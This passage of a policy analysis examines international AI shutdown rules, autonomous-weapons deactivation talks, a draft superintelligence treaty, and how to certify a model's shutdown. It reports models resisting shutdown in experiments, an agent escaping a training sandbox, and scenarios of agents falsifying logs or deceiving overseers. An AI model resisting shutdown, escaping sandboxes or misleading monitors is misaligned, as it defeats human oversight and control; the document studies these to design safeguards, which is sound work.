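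The host also needs to know that the developer can carry out the order. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said lawmakers may need to decide whether AI laboratories must have a kill switch that outsiders can check (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*). Under a treaty, those outsiders could include inspectors from countries whose citizens use the system.

Other governments also need to hear about an order when the host issues it. The June letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later, and Axios reported uncertainty among allies, which suggests they had little or no warning. Keeping a security flaw secret can be sensible because describing it may help attackers, but the order itself cannot stay secret for long once a widely used model disappears. The host could send each party a short notice naming the system, the operations that must stop, the general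 reason and the date of the next review. An emergency order should not have to wait for replies.

Hospitals and other critical users need a way to keep working, but the right one depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, the host can safely exempt a hospital, as the United States exempted selected organisations in June. The parties would have to agree in advance which kinds of users qualify, so that a hospital in Lyon has the same claim to an exemption as one in Boston. If the model itself is acting against instructions, an exemption would leave a dangerous system running where a failure would do the most harm. These users need a fallback instead, such as the backup or earlier version mentioned in H.R. 9917. Anthropic already does something like this on a small scale when it passes requests blocked by Fable to Claude Opus 4.8. Critical users would have to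 test the fallback regularly, since an older model may not work with software written for its successor.

The hardest risk to control is that a host will use a shutdown as economic pressure. American kill switches on chips raise the same worry. The evidence doesn't show that the June order was intended as economic pressure, since it also hurt an American company and its American customers. But Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and foreign governments could reasonably wonder why. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 release to vetted partners in June, at the government's request. If the government helps choose who gets a new model first, foreign companies may fall behind their American competitors without being formally cut off.

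A technical weakness partly protected foreign users in June. Anthropic could not separate them from Americans, so the order also cut off American businesses, which could complain to their members of Congress. A developer with reliable nationality checks could have kept the models on for Americans and cut off everybody else, and the pressure to end the suspension would probably have been weaker. An agreement could replace this accidental protection with a rule requiring safety orders to treat domestic and foreign users alike, unless the host shows that the danger comes from particular users. If the order had also been set to lapse after a week without independent confirmation, Commerce would have had to justify it by 19 June or let access resume.

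Governments will insist on an exception for national security, which was the stated ground for the June order. If the exception were as broad as the one in the Council of Europe convention, the host could ignore the rule on equal treatment whenever it chose. A narrower exception might let the host withhold evidence and restrict named users or countries, but still require it to notify the other parties and keep a fallback available for hospitals.

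## Human control in the autonomous weapons talks and in draft superintelligence treaties

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both exclude military AI. Governments discuss human control of weapons separately, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on *lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and its drafts included a clause on deactivating them.

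Researchers who fear AI far more capable than people have drafted a different kind of treaty, which would stop anyone from building such a system by controlling the chips needed to train it. It would therefore not depend on people being able to switch the system off.

### What people are supposed to control

The Dutch chair of the expert group worked from a *rolling text*, a draft revised as the talks went on. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person sets the target parameters beforehand. An example would be a drone sent to look for tanks in a valley that then chooses a tank and attacks it.

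Nobody overrides such a weapon's choice of target in the way a driver overrides steering. Human control has to come from limits that people set before the attack, or from the ability to call it off. The draft's term for this is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It is needed, according to the text, so that the weapon's use complies with international law, in particular international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight. The draft does not define the phrase, but it lists measures that states "should" take:

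- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself;
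- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

"Context-appropriate" is a reasonable qualifier, because a ship's defence against incoming missiles has only seconds to react and few civilians nearby, while a drone over a city may have more time and many civilians below. But it also lets each army decide what the context requires, much as "appropriate and proportionate" does for companies under the AI Act.

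### A deactivation clause that needs no switch

The draft asks states to ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of "and/or", a state could follow the clause without giving anyone the means to deactivate the weapon. A drone that destroys itself after forty minutes would comply, even if its operator had no way to stop it after seeing, five minutes in, that it was following a school bus.

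One military reason to allow this is that a remote off switch needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or perhaps take over. UN Regulation No. 79 requires a car being parked by remote control to stop when it loses the signal, but a weapon that did the same would be easy to disable by jamming. A timer works without a link. Drafters could still ask for both, a switch to use while the link works and a timer for when it fails.

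"Timely" has no figure attached, so an engineer cannot test a drone against it. The CCW has previously set numerical limits that an engineer can test a batch of mines against. Its 1996 amended protocol on mines covers anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

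The mines protocol also uses "self-deactivating" for a munition that becomes permanently inoperable when a part such as its battery runs out. In vehicle rules, a driver can switch a deactivated system back on. An AI agreement that borrowed from both would have to define deactivation as either permanent or reversible. The weapons draft also doesn't define a safe state, although a missile deactivated in flight will still fall to the ground.

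Late in the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended keeping the clause on the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, which was still in the chair's paper in the final week. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also urged states to keep the detail in the paragraph on human judgement and control.

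The ICRC also wanted rules beyond human control, because it doubted that control would be enough when the target is a person. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters when the weapon arrives, and an off switch would help them only if somebody were watching.

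### How consensus changed the words

Any party to the CCW can block a decision. The rolling text opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state could reopen an agreed paragraph on the last day.

The United States opposed the term "human control" and in March 2026 proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. It said that existing law did not require the stricter standard, which could restrict legitimate military capabilities. The two phrases would lead to different inspections, because a commander can show judgement and care before launching a weapon that nobody can recall, whereas control suggests that somebody can still affect the weapon after launch.

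Russia accepted the idea of human control but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under that approach, a deactivation switch would be one option among many. By contrast, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The draft only told states to ensure control and did not prohibit systems for lacking it.

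As part of the compromise, "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgment" by the final session. In the old version "human" naturally describes both nouns, but in the new one a reader could argue that the control may belong to a machine. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to go with both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but said it could accept the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

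An earlier rolling text called on states to make the effects of autonomous weapons adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair dropped this language from the December version, and Human Rights Watch objected. By July, similar language was back in paragraph 39(c) of the draft report that the ICRC endorsed. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), American and Russian diplomats had the requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation deleted on the last day of the September session. They also removed a reference to ethical considerations and a requirement that humans review targets chosen by AI before a strike.

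Xinhua's summary describes a closed meeting with the UN cameras off and civil-society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers, and the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. The deactivation clause is not among the deletions listed in the summary, but those are only examples.

American rules adopted in 2023 contained provisions similar to several of the deleted ones, including reliance on human judgement to check autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered an update of the rules in June 2026, but the new version had not appeared by late September. A government may therefore follow a rule at home and still refuse to make it an international obligation, partly because it can change a domestic rule whenever it likes.

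The group formally adopted its report on 4 September, after the chair proposed stopping the clock so the meeting could run on. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. By then, more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the group's work, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

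### The November review conference

The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted broad support for a treaty halfway through the conference. The proposal on the table was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last two days. Løvold favours a treaty, but the sequence is specific enough to be useful:

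1. By Thursday evening the key parts were in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand.
3. Overnight it became a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
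4. At about 2 a.m. the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is finished. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it.

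A voting rule would not necessarily have allowed the proposal to pass. If all 128 parties had voted and all 98 supporters were parties, the supporters would have met a two-thirds threshold of 86 votes but fallen short of the 103 needed for the four-fifths majority that the 1958 vehicle agreement requires. The 98 also include states that Stop Killer Robots counted as only open to negotiating.

A majority of countries cannot bind those with the most advanced weapons. Governments that wanted a landmine ban left the CCW process and agreed on one in 1997, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined it. An AI shutdown treaty made the same way, without the United States, could still set a standard for other countries, but it would not cover the American companies that build many of the leading models. Negotiating by consensus brings countries like the United States and Russia into the talks,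 but it also lets them decide how binding the wording is.

### No outside inspector

The weapons text leaves verification almost entirely to individual states. Each state should review the legality of its own weapons, test them in realistic simulations, review significant changes to how they choose targets, and train personnel. It must also investigate its own incidents. The December version encourages states to voluntarily share their practices on legal reviews, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. It provides no shared test or certificate, and gives no country the right to inspect another's weapons.

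Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye recorded a narrow interpretation of it. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. It said that the references to human judgement and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It also understood "must" to reflect only obligations that each state already had.

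If other governments agree with Türkiye, neither of the main verbs adds a duty, because "should" only makes a recommendation and "must" only repeats existing law. The GGE on LAWS draft put its deactivation clause under "should", so even if the clause remained unchanged through the last night, a state that built a weapon with no way to stop it would only be disregarding a recommendation.

One useful practice that evening was the chair's reading of an agreed interpretation into the record. He explained that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. An army therefore cannot take a weapon out of the definition by saying that it designed the autonomous mode for rare use. A shutdown treaty could likewise define AI systems by capability, because a company's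 description of its chatbot as a writing assistant is poor evidence of what the model can do with access to a computer.

### A treaty against building the system at all

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, holds that nobody should build *superintelligence*, AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's full draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which could admit other countries, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks.

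| Part of the agreement | What it does | How the parties check |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations; requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Monitoring of what chips are doing |
| Control of chips | Locates AI chips, gathers them in monitored facilities and tracks new production | Supply-chain records, compulsory reports, power use, intelligence, challenge inspections |
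| Limits on research | Bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify | Interviews and whistleblowers |
| Enforcement | Export controls, sanctions and visa bans; disruption of a superintelligence project "if needed" | Intelligence and inspections |

The "operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. They are a convenient measure because they depend on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, all of which an inspector can estimate from outside. A *challenge inspection* is an inspection that a party demands because it suspects a violation.

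The agreement's limits are strict enough to forbid anyone from retraining some existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

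They consider the limits verifiable because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but a training run could reach the ceiling with far fewer. An Nvidia B200 chip running at half its peak speed performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand of them would reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about six days, and a hundred would reach it in about two months. Inspectors would need a nearly complete count of the world's chips to catch every violation. Missing a hundred chips would not by itself be a catastrophe, because one run just above the ceiling should produce a model weaker than today's best, unless training methods have improved greatly.

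"Disrupt" is also broad enough to include sabotage. The accused country may deny that it has a superintelligence project, and its accusers may have only intelligence reports as evidence. H.R. 9917 has a milder version of this problem because it sets no standard of proof. A mistake between nuclear powers could start a war, so drafters should define the evidence required for disruption at least as carefully as the limits on training.

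### Halting development is different from stopping a system

The agreement would let governments halt AI development by controlling hardware, but it would not certify that a finished system obeys a stop command. An inspector could confirm that the chips in a data center were running an existing model rather than training a new one, but this would not show what the model would do if its operator told it to stop.

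Scher and colleagues' reasons for wanting a halt are also reasons to distrust an override duty for very capable systems. Because an AI model's behaviour emerges from training, nobody can reliably explain its choices or predict how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Developers have not fully succeeded in stopping current models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes. A certificate showing that a model stopped during a test would be weak evidence that it would stop in an emergency unlike the test, and weaker still if the model could recognise tests.

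Scher and colleagues reject licensing as a solution because they believe a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity. When a car fails in use, regulators can recall it and amend the test, but if the first failure is irreversible, nobody can apply the lesson. Scher and colleagues also think that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align such a system with human values.

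This conclusion depends heavily on its premises. Scher and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but it doesn't measure the risk itself, and respondents had no past cases from which to estimate. Even if the estimates are wrong, treaty drafters have reason not to rely on a stop test for a system that may plan better than its testers.

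The argument is much weaker for existing models, because people have so far been able to stop them and regulators can still learn from failures. The halt would leave these models in use, so an agent could still break into another company's servers even if every government complied with the limits on training. An override duty would remain useful for these models.

But the chip controls would make such a duty easier to enforce. If governments had located most AI chips and gathered them in monitored buildings, an official with a shutdown order would know where to look for copies of the model.

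### Objections to a halt

Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for their agreement. They want a text ready for when leaders change their minds, and propose to build up to the full agreement in stages. The weapons talks suggest that governments are far from ready. In November the United States and Russia would not commit to negotiating limits on one class of weapon, even though no inspectors were involved. The comparison is imperfect, because a government that came to fear losing control of its own AI would gain safety from a halt, whereas countries that have weapons mostly see limits on them as a sacrifice.

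A partial halt would cause only a short delay. By one estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and the next competitor would probably take a couple of years if China paused as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. The agreement therefore has to cover every country capable of developing advanced AI, including those with no seat on the council.

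That concentration of power could be abused, since whoever controls the chips could deny computing power to rivals or political opponents. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but think the present race carries a greater risk of it. They may be right, but under the draft, smaller countries would have to trust the United States and China with a resource that their hospitals and businesses will increasingly depend on. The June suspension of two Claude models gives those countries a reason to hesitate.

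A country may hide a project from inspectors, and inspectors may carry away commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each verify compliance by their own means as well as through the shared body, so that neither has to trust the other or the body. This does more to address mistrust than to prevent leaks, which they accept as a drawback, along with lost benefits from AI, losses to industry and the end of the American lead.

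The most serious technical objection is that training keeps getting more efficient. As methods improve, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations becomes more capable, so a fixed ceiling gives less protection each year. The draft lets the parties change the thresholds, and it bans research that would make them obsolete. But if the parties lower the ceiling, inspectors must find smaller groups of chips. The research ban is even harder to check, because a new algorithm can begin as a few pages of mathematics. Scher and colleagues accept that such advances could make the agreement less effective, and they use this to argue for acting soon, before chips spread further and become easier to make.

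### How a halt ends, and how a country leaves

MIRI's proposed halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, perhaps for decades. Governments may hesitate to sign something so open-ended. If the parties never agree on what "safely" means, a country that is behind in AI can prolong the halt by insisting that nobody has met the standard.

An agreement could run for a fixed period instead. It would create an organisation at the start to specify, by the end of the period, the conditions under which development could safely resume. The parties would not have to write those conditions now, when they know least. But the period might end before researchers knew enough to set the conditions, and companies would have a strong incentive to prepare to race as soon as it ended.

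If the halt lapses when the parties disagree at the deadline, any country that wants to resume only has to block an extension. If the halt continues, any country that wants to keep it can block the conditions for resuming. The CCW works the same way, since states that are content with existing law need only withhold consent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this kind of default by letting a majority of the parties decide, after 25 years, how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent.

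Drafters also have to decide when a country may leave. A right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances makes governments more willing to join, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes one, with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. A country with a thousand AI chips could cross the training ceiling within a week, well before a three-month notice period ended, though reaching superintelligence from there would take much longer.

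A halt could therefore require longer notice than the nuclear treaty does, and require a departing country's chips to stay monitored until the notice period ended. But the chips would be on that country's territory. If it expelled the inspectors early, the other parties would know it had broken the agreement, but would need sanctions or force to stop it.

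## What the clauses share, where they differ, and a worked example

Nearly every rule and proposal discussed so far names an action and who may trigger it. Far fewer set a time limit, and only the UN vehicle regulations require other countries to accept a test result. The table omits the Council of Europe convention, which doesn't require anyone to be able to stop a system, and the diesel rules, which concern emissions. Both still matter for the draft clause below.

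| Rule or proposal | Who triggers | What stops | Time limit | Safe state | Exceptions | Proof | Who must recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 road traffic convention, Article 8(5bis) | Driver | Driving system, by override or switch | None | None | Systems that meet UN technical rules | None specified | No certificate |
| Steering assistance, Regulations 79 and 171 | Driver | Steering yields at 50 newtons, or switches off | None for yielding | Safe stop, under Regulation 171 only | Exemptions for new technology | Track tests and documents | Countries that apply the Regulation |
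| Automated lane keeping, Regulation 157 | Driver, or the car if nobody takes over | Automated driving | Minimum of 10 seconds, no general maximum | Standstill with hazard lights on | Imminent collision, severe failure | Audit, track and road tests | Countries that apply the Regulation |
| Emergency braking, Regulation 131 | Driver | Automatic braking | Returns within 15 minutes | None | Damaged sensor, snow plough, towing | Type-approval tests | Countries that apply the Regulation |
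| Driverless vehicles, Regulation 185 | User, system or remote staff | Automated driving | Unsettled for user requests | Mitigated risk condition | User unfit to drive (proposed) | Safety case, audits, tests, monitoring | Countries that apply the Regulation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Person the deployer assigns | One deployer's system | None | Required but undefined | "Appropriate and proportionate" | Mostly self-assessment | EU countries only |
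| H.R. 9917, July draft | Homeland Security | Inference, access or the whole system | No figure | None | Structured testing, 30-day repairs | Government check after an order | Nobody abroad |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Advanced models | "Immediate" | None specified | Company already acting | Demonstration, independent audits | Nobody abroad |
| June 2026 export order | Commerce Department | Foreigners' access | Immediate | None | Americans | None | No certificate |
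| Weapons draft, December 2025 | Operator, or the weapon itself | The weapon | "Timely" | None | "And/or" makes the switch optional | Each state's own review | Nobody |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Member governments | Large training runs | Ban applies before training | None | Smaller runs with approval | Chip monitoring, inspections | No certificate |

The rules that require countries to recognise each other's approvals mostly cover one narrow action on a fixed product that a laboratory can measure. The AI proposals cover more, up to shutting down a whole system, but contain little that a laboratory could certify. Regulation 185 is an exception among the existing rules because it requires countries to recognise approvals that rest largely on a safety case. Drafters of an AI agreement would be wiser to require recognition only for results that another laboratory could reproduce, and to let foreign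 inspectors read the remaining evidence.

The person who wants to stop the system in a car is usually sitting beside it, whereas under the American proposals an official orders a company to act and the company's staff carry out the order. Each step adds a delay, and none of the texts limits all of these delays.

Exceptions also vary in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can see whether a truck has a snow plough on the front, but a provider and a regulator can argue for months about what is "proportionate".

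### How fast a hosted model can stop

In this example, a developer serves one frontier model from three data centres. Sites 1 and 2 are in country A, and site 3 is in country B. Both countries have joined an AI agreement, and so has country C, which has many users but no data centre that runs the model.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a useful starting point for a time limit, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the stop works. A monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, the inference software finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses. The 35 seconds come from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control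 Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it.

Those 35 seconds begin only when somebody has decided to stop the job. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, described an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox. Stopping it took more than 250 times as long as 35 seconds, so a clause that covered only the final step would have missed nearly all of the delay. The draft below therefore also limits how long staff may take to react to an alert.

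UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the text of Alex Sobel's amendment, would also require regulations to prepare for a shutdown, covering shutdown equipment, secure channels for the minister's orders and regular emergency exercises. Before a data centre could resume operations, its operator would have to report the incident and take measures to prevent another. The British government rejected the last-resort power, but these supporting duties would suit an agreement in which each host country keeps control of its own data centres.

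A secure channel is necessary because an attacker could use the switch too. In the June debate on the British bill, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). A forged order to the imaginary developer could cut off every customer in three countries at once.

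### A draft clause

The draft covers the imaginary model and its three sites. The numbers in the middle column, in italics, are illustrative. "Operator" means the developer that runs the model, and "host authority" means the body that country A or country B has put in charge of shutdown orders.

| Element | Draft text | Case that supports it or warns against the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This clause applies from the first time the model can run code or send messages, including during tests. | The Council of Europe convention supports covering tests that may harm outsiders. The EU and H.R. 9917 exclusions for testing warn against waiting for release. |
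| Action | On an order, the operator shall end all inference by the model and its modified versions at sites 1, 2 and 3, stop any software its agents have started there, and revoke the agents' credentials. | The June 2026 suspension warns against cutting off customers and calling it a shutdown. California's SB 1047 supports limiting the duty to copies the operator controls. |
| Authorised persons | Any *1* of the operator's named duty officers may order a shutdown. So may either host authority, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger to life, critical services or other people's computers. At a site in the other host country, its order lapses after *6 hours* unless that country confirms it. | Factory emergency stops support letting one person act alone. H.R. 9917 warns against a trigger with no standard of proof. |
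| Time limit | The operator shall end inference at every site within *60 seconds* of an authenticated order. If the stop system fails, inference shall end too. Staff shall order a shutdown within *15 minutes* of a serious alert unless they identify it as false. | OpenAI's 35 seconds support a short limit. Regulation 157 warns against a minimum with no maximum. |
| Safe state | The operator may use the *60 seconds* to finish or reverse a step in progress, but shall not begin a new task. It shall then keep the model off, block automatic restarts, and preserve the weights and records. | The controlled stop of a robot arm supports this. Article 14 of the AI Act warns against leaving "safe state" undefined. |
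| Critical users | The operator shall keep a fallback for registered users such as hospitals, ready within *10 minutes* and independent of the model and its stop system. It shall test the fallback every *3 months* and register users from all parties on equal terms. | H.R. 9917 supports a backup or earlier version. The June 2026 order warns against leaving foreign users without a claim to one. |
| Exceptions | A named person may delay the shutdown of *1* site by up to *5 minutes* to prevent an immediate danger to life of a kind listed in the certificate. The ordering authority may permit isolated runs for an investigation. No other exception applies, and the model's own prediction of harm does not count. | Regulation 157 warns against letting the system decide when it may resist. The diesel rulings support a strict limit on protective exceptions. |
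| Logs | The operator shall record every alert, order, delay and failed attempt, and the time of the last output at each site. It shall send the records immediately to storage that the model cannot alter, and keep them for *2 years*. | Regulation 157 supports a compulsory recorder but warns against omitting failed attempts. |
| Drills | Inspectors shall order *4* unannounced shutdowns a year at times they choose, at least *1* of them with all three sites at peak load. Any party may send an observer. | Sobel's amendment supports regular exercises. Regulation 79 warns against testing an override only in an easy bend. |
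| Model trials | Before approval, a laboratory shall test whether the model interferes with a shutdown in *300* different situations, each run once with signs of a test and once without. Any interference blocks approval until the operator has corrected the cause and passed a new set of trials. | Diesel defeat devices warn against relying on one recognisable test. |
| Restart | The model shall stay off until the authority accepts an incident report and the corrective measures. A government order lapses after *7 days* unless an independent panel confirms it. | Sobel's amendment supports conditions for restarting. The draft rule that only an officer could release a crashed vehicle warns against depending on officials who may be out of reach. |
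| Updates | The operator shall obtain new approval before it uses new weights, gives the model new tools or changes the stop system. It shall report other changes within *7 days*. | The 1958 vehicle agreement supports notice of changes. The AI Act's exception for planned learning warns against exempting the stop. |
| Recognition | Every party shall accept the drill and trial results without repeating the tests, and may read the evidence behind them. Each party applies its own law on liability. | The 1958 agreement supports recognition. The confidential file on Tesla's system warns against recognition without access. |
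| Suspension | The issuing authority shall suspend the certificate within *24 hours* of a failed drill, a refused inspection, the discovery of an unlisted site, or evidence that the model resists shutdown in use. The operator shall keep the model off until it passes a new test. Any party may suspend the certificate on its own territory at once. | The 1958 agreement's three months and H.R. 9917's 30 days for repairs warn against long grace periods. |

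Governments would probably fight most over the rule on authorised persons. It lets country A's authority stop a data centre in country B for six hours without anyone in country B agreeing first. Country B gets the same power over sites 1 and 2, but it has fewer sites and perhaps more to lose. Country B could insist on deciding for itself from the start, as most governments do with other foreign orders, but then site 3 could keep running for hours while officials read the request, and an agent cut off at sites 1 and 2 might continue from there. Six hours of lost service seems to me the smaller risk, provided the authority must publish its reasons afterwards and cannot renew the order on the same evidence.

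Requiring a model to stop when the stop system fails prevents it from escaping a shutdown by disabling the switch, but it also turns an ordinary fault in the switch into an outage in all three countries. The fallback therefore has to be independent of the switch. If an operator put both behind one permission system, a fault there would cut off the hospital and its backup together.

New weights would need new approval, but the laboratory would not have to repeat every test, which matters because developers release models every few weeks. It would repeat the trials each time, because training may have changed how the model behaves. Much of the evidence about the switch could carry over, because refusing an inference request works the same way for any model. The laboratory would therefore repeat the drill only if the operator had changed the stop system or the sites.

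### Testing the switch

A drill can test whether the operator's staff can end inference at every listed site within the limit. It could run as follows.

1. Inspectors choose a time without telling the operator and place their own measuring equipment at the three sites.
2. They begin sending harmless requests to the model from outside and record the answers.
3. A host authority sends the order over the secure channel, marked so that staff treat it exactly like a real one.
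4. Inspectors record the last answer from each site and compare the operator's logs with network traffic and power use.
5. They check that no agent is still using its credentials and that registered hospitals have reached the fallback.
6. They wait long enough to see whether any server restarts the model by itself, and then release the order.

The independent measurements are important because an inspector who read only the operator's logs could be misled. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent gives its operator falsified logs, so the company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. An inspector relying on those logs would record the drill as passed.

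The certificate must also name the "intervention owner" (Feldgoise and colleagues' term) at each site. A drill is an easy way to check whether the telephone number for site 3 still works.

Four successful drills a year are still weak evidence about rare failures. Even a switch that failed half the time could pass all four. Much of the confidence has to come from examining the design, as with brakes, and from inexpensive tests of the parts. An operator could start 3,000 dummy jobs overnight and order the system to stop each one, without disturbing customers. The full drill then tests what the dummy jobs leave out, such as the staff, the secure channel and all three sites under load.

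None of this requires the model to cooperate while the switch is working, but the model still needs testing because a capable one could stop the switch from working or stop anyone from using it. Colgan and colleagues note that it might persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown, or compromise the computers that carry the order. A drill with a well-behaved model doesn't test whether the shutdown would still work if the model did any of these things.

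### Testing the model

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives a definition that a laboratory could adapt: an agent should shut down when asked to in specified circumstances, should not try to prevent such requests, and should otherwise do its work competently. The last condition matters because a model that stops whenever a web page contains the word "stop" would pass every shutdown trial, but anybody could disable it by putting that word on a web page. The trials should therefore include false orders that the model ought to ignore.

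In the best-known experiment, the wording of instructions greatly changed how often models resisted shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. After an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the instruction stated that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent.

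A certifier could therefore have reported 72 or 2 per cent for the same model, depending on one sentence in the prompt. If the developer chose the sentence, it would naturally choose the one that produced 2 per cent. The laboratory should vary the wording across trials and include instructions as vague as those customers actually give.

Thorstad warns against reading too much into these results. The experiment used one task, letting the model continue would have caused no harm, and most of the thirteen models gave little cause for concern. Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to shut down. These are fair objections to using the experiment as evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. But a model that stops only after a careful explanation is still a problem for a certifier, because whoever gives the order in an emergency may not have time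 to write one.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model interferes with a shutdown with probability *p* in each trial, and a laboratory runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no interference at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high value of *p* makes a clean result unlikely, so the laboratory can look for the value at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

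Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If there are no failures in n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim of "below 1 per cent", and 3,000 support "below 0.1 per cent". Drug-safety researchers use the same formula, called the rule of three, when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975.

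Even the stronger claim allows some failures. If customers and staff try to stop the hypothetical model's agents 10,000 times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means ten failures a day.

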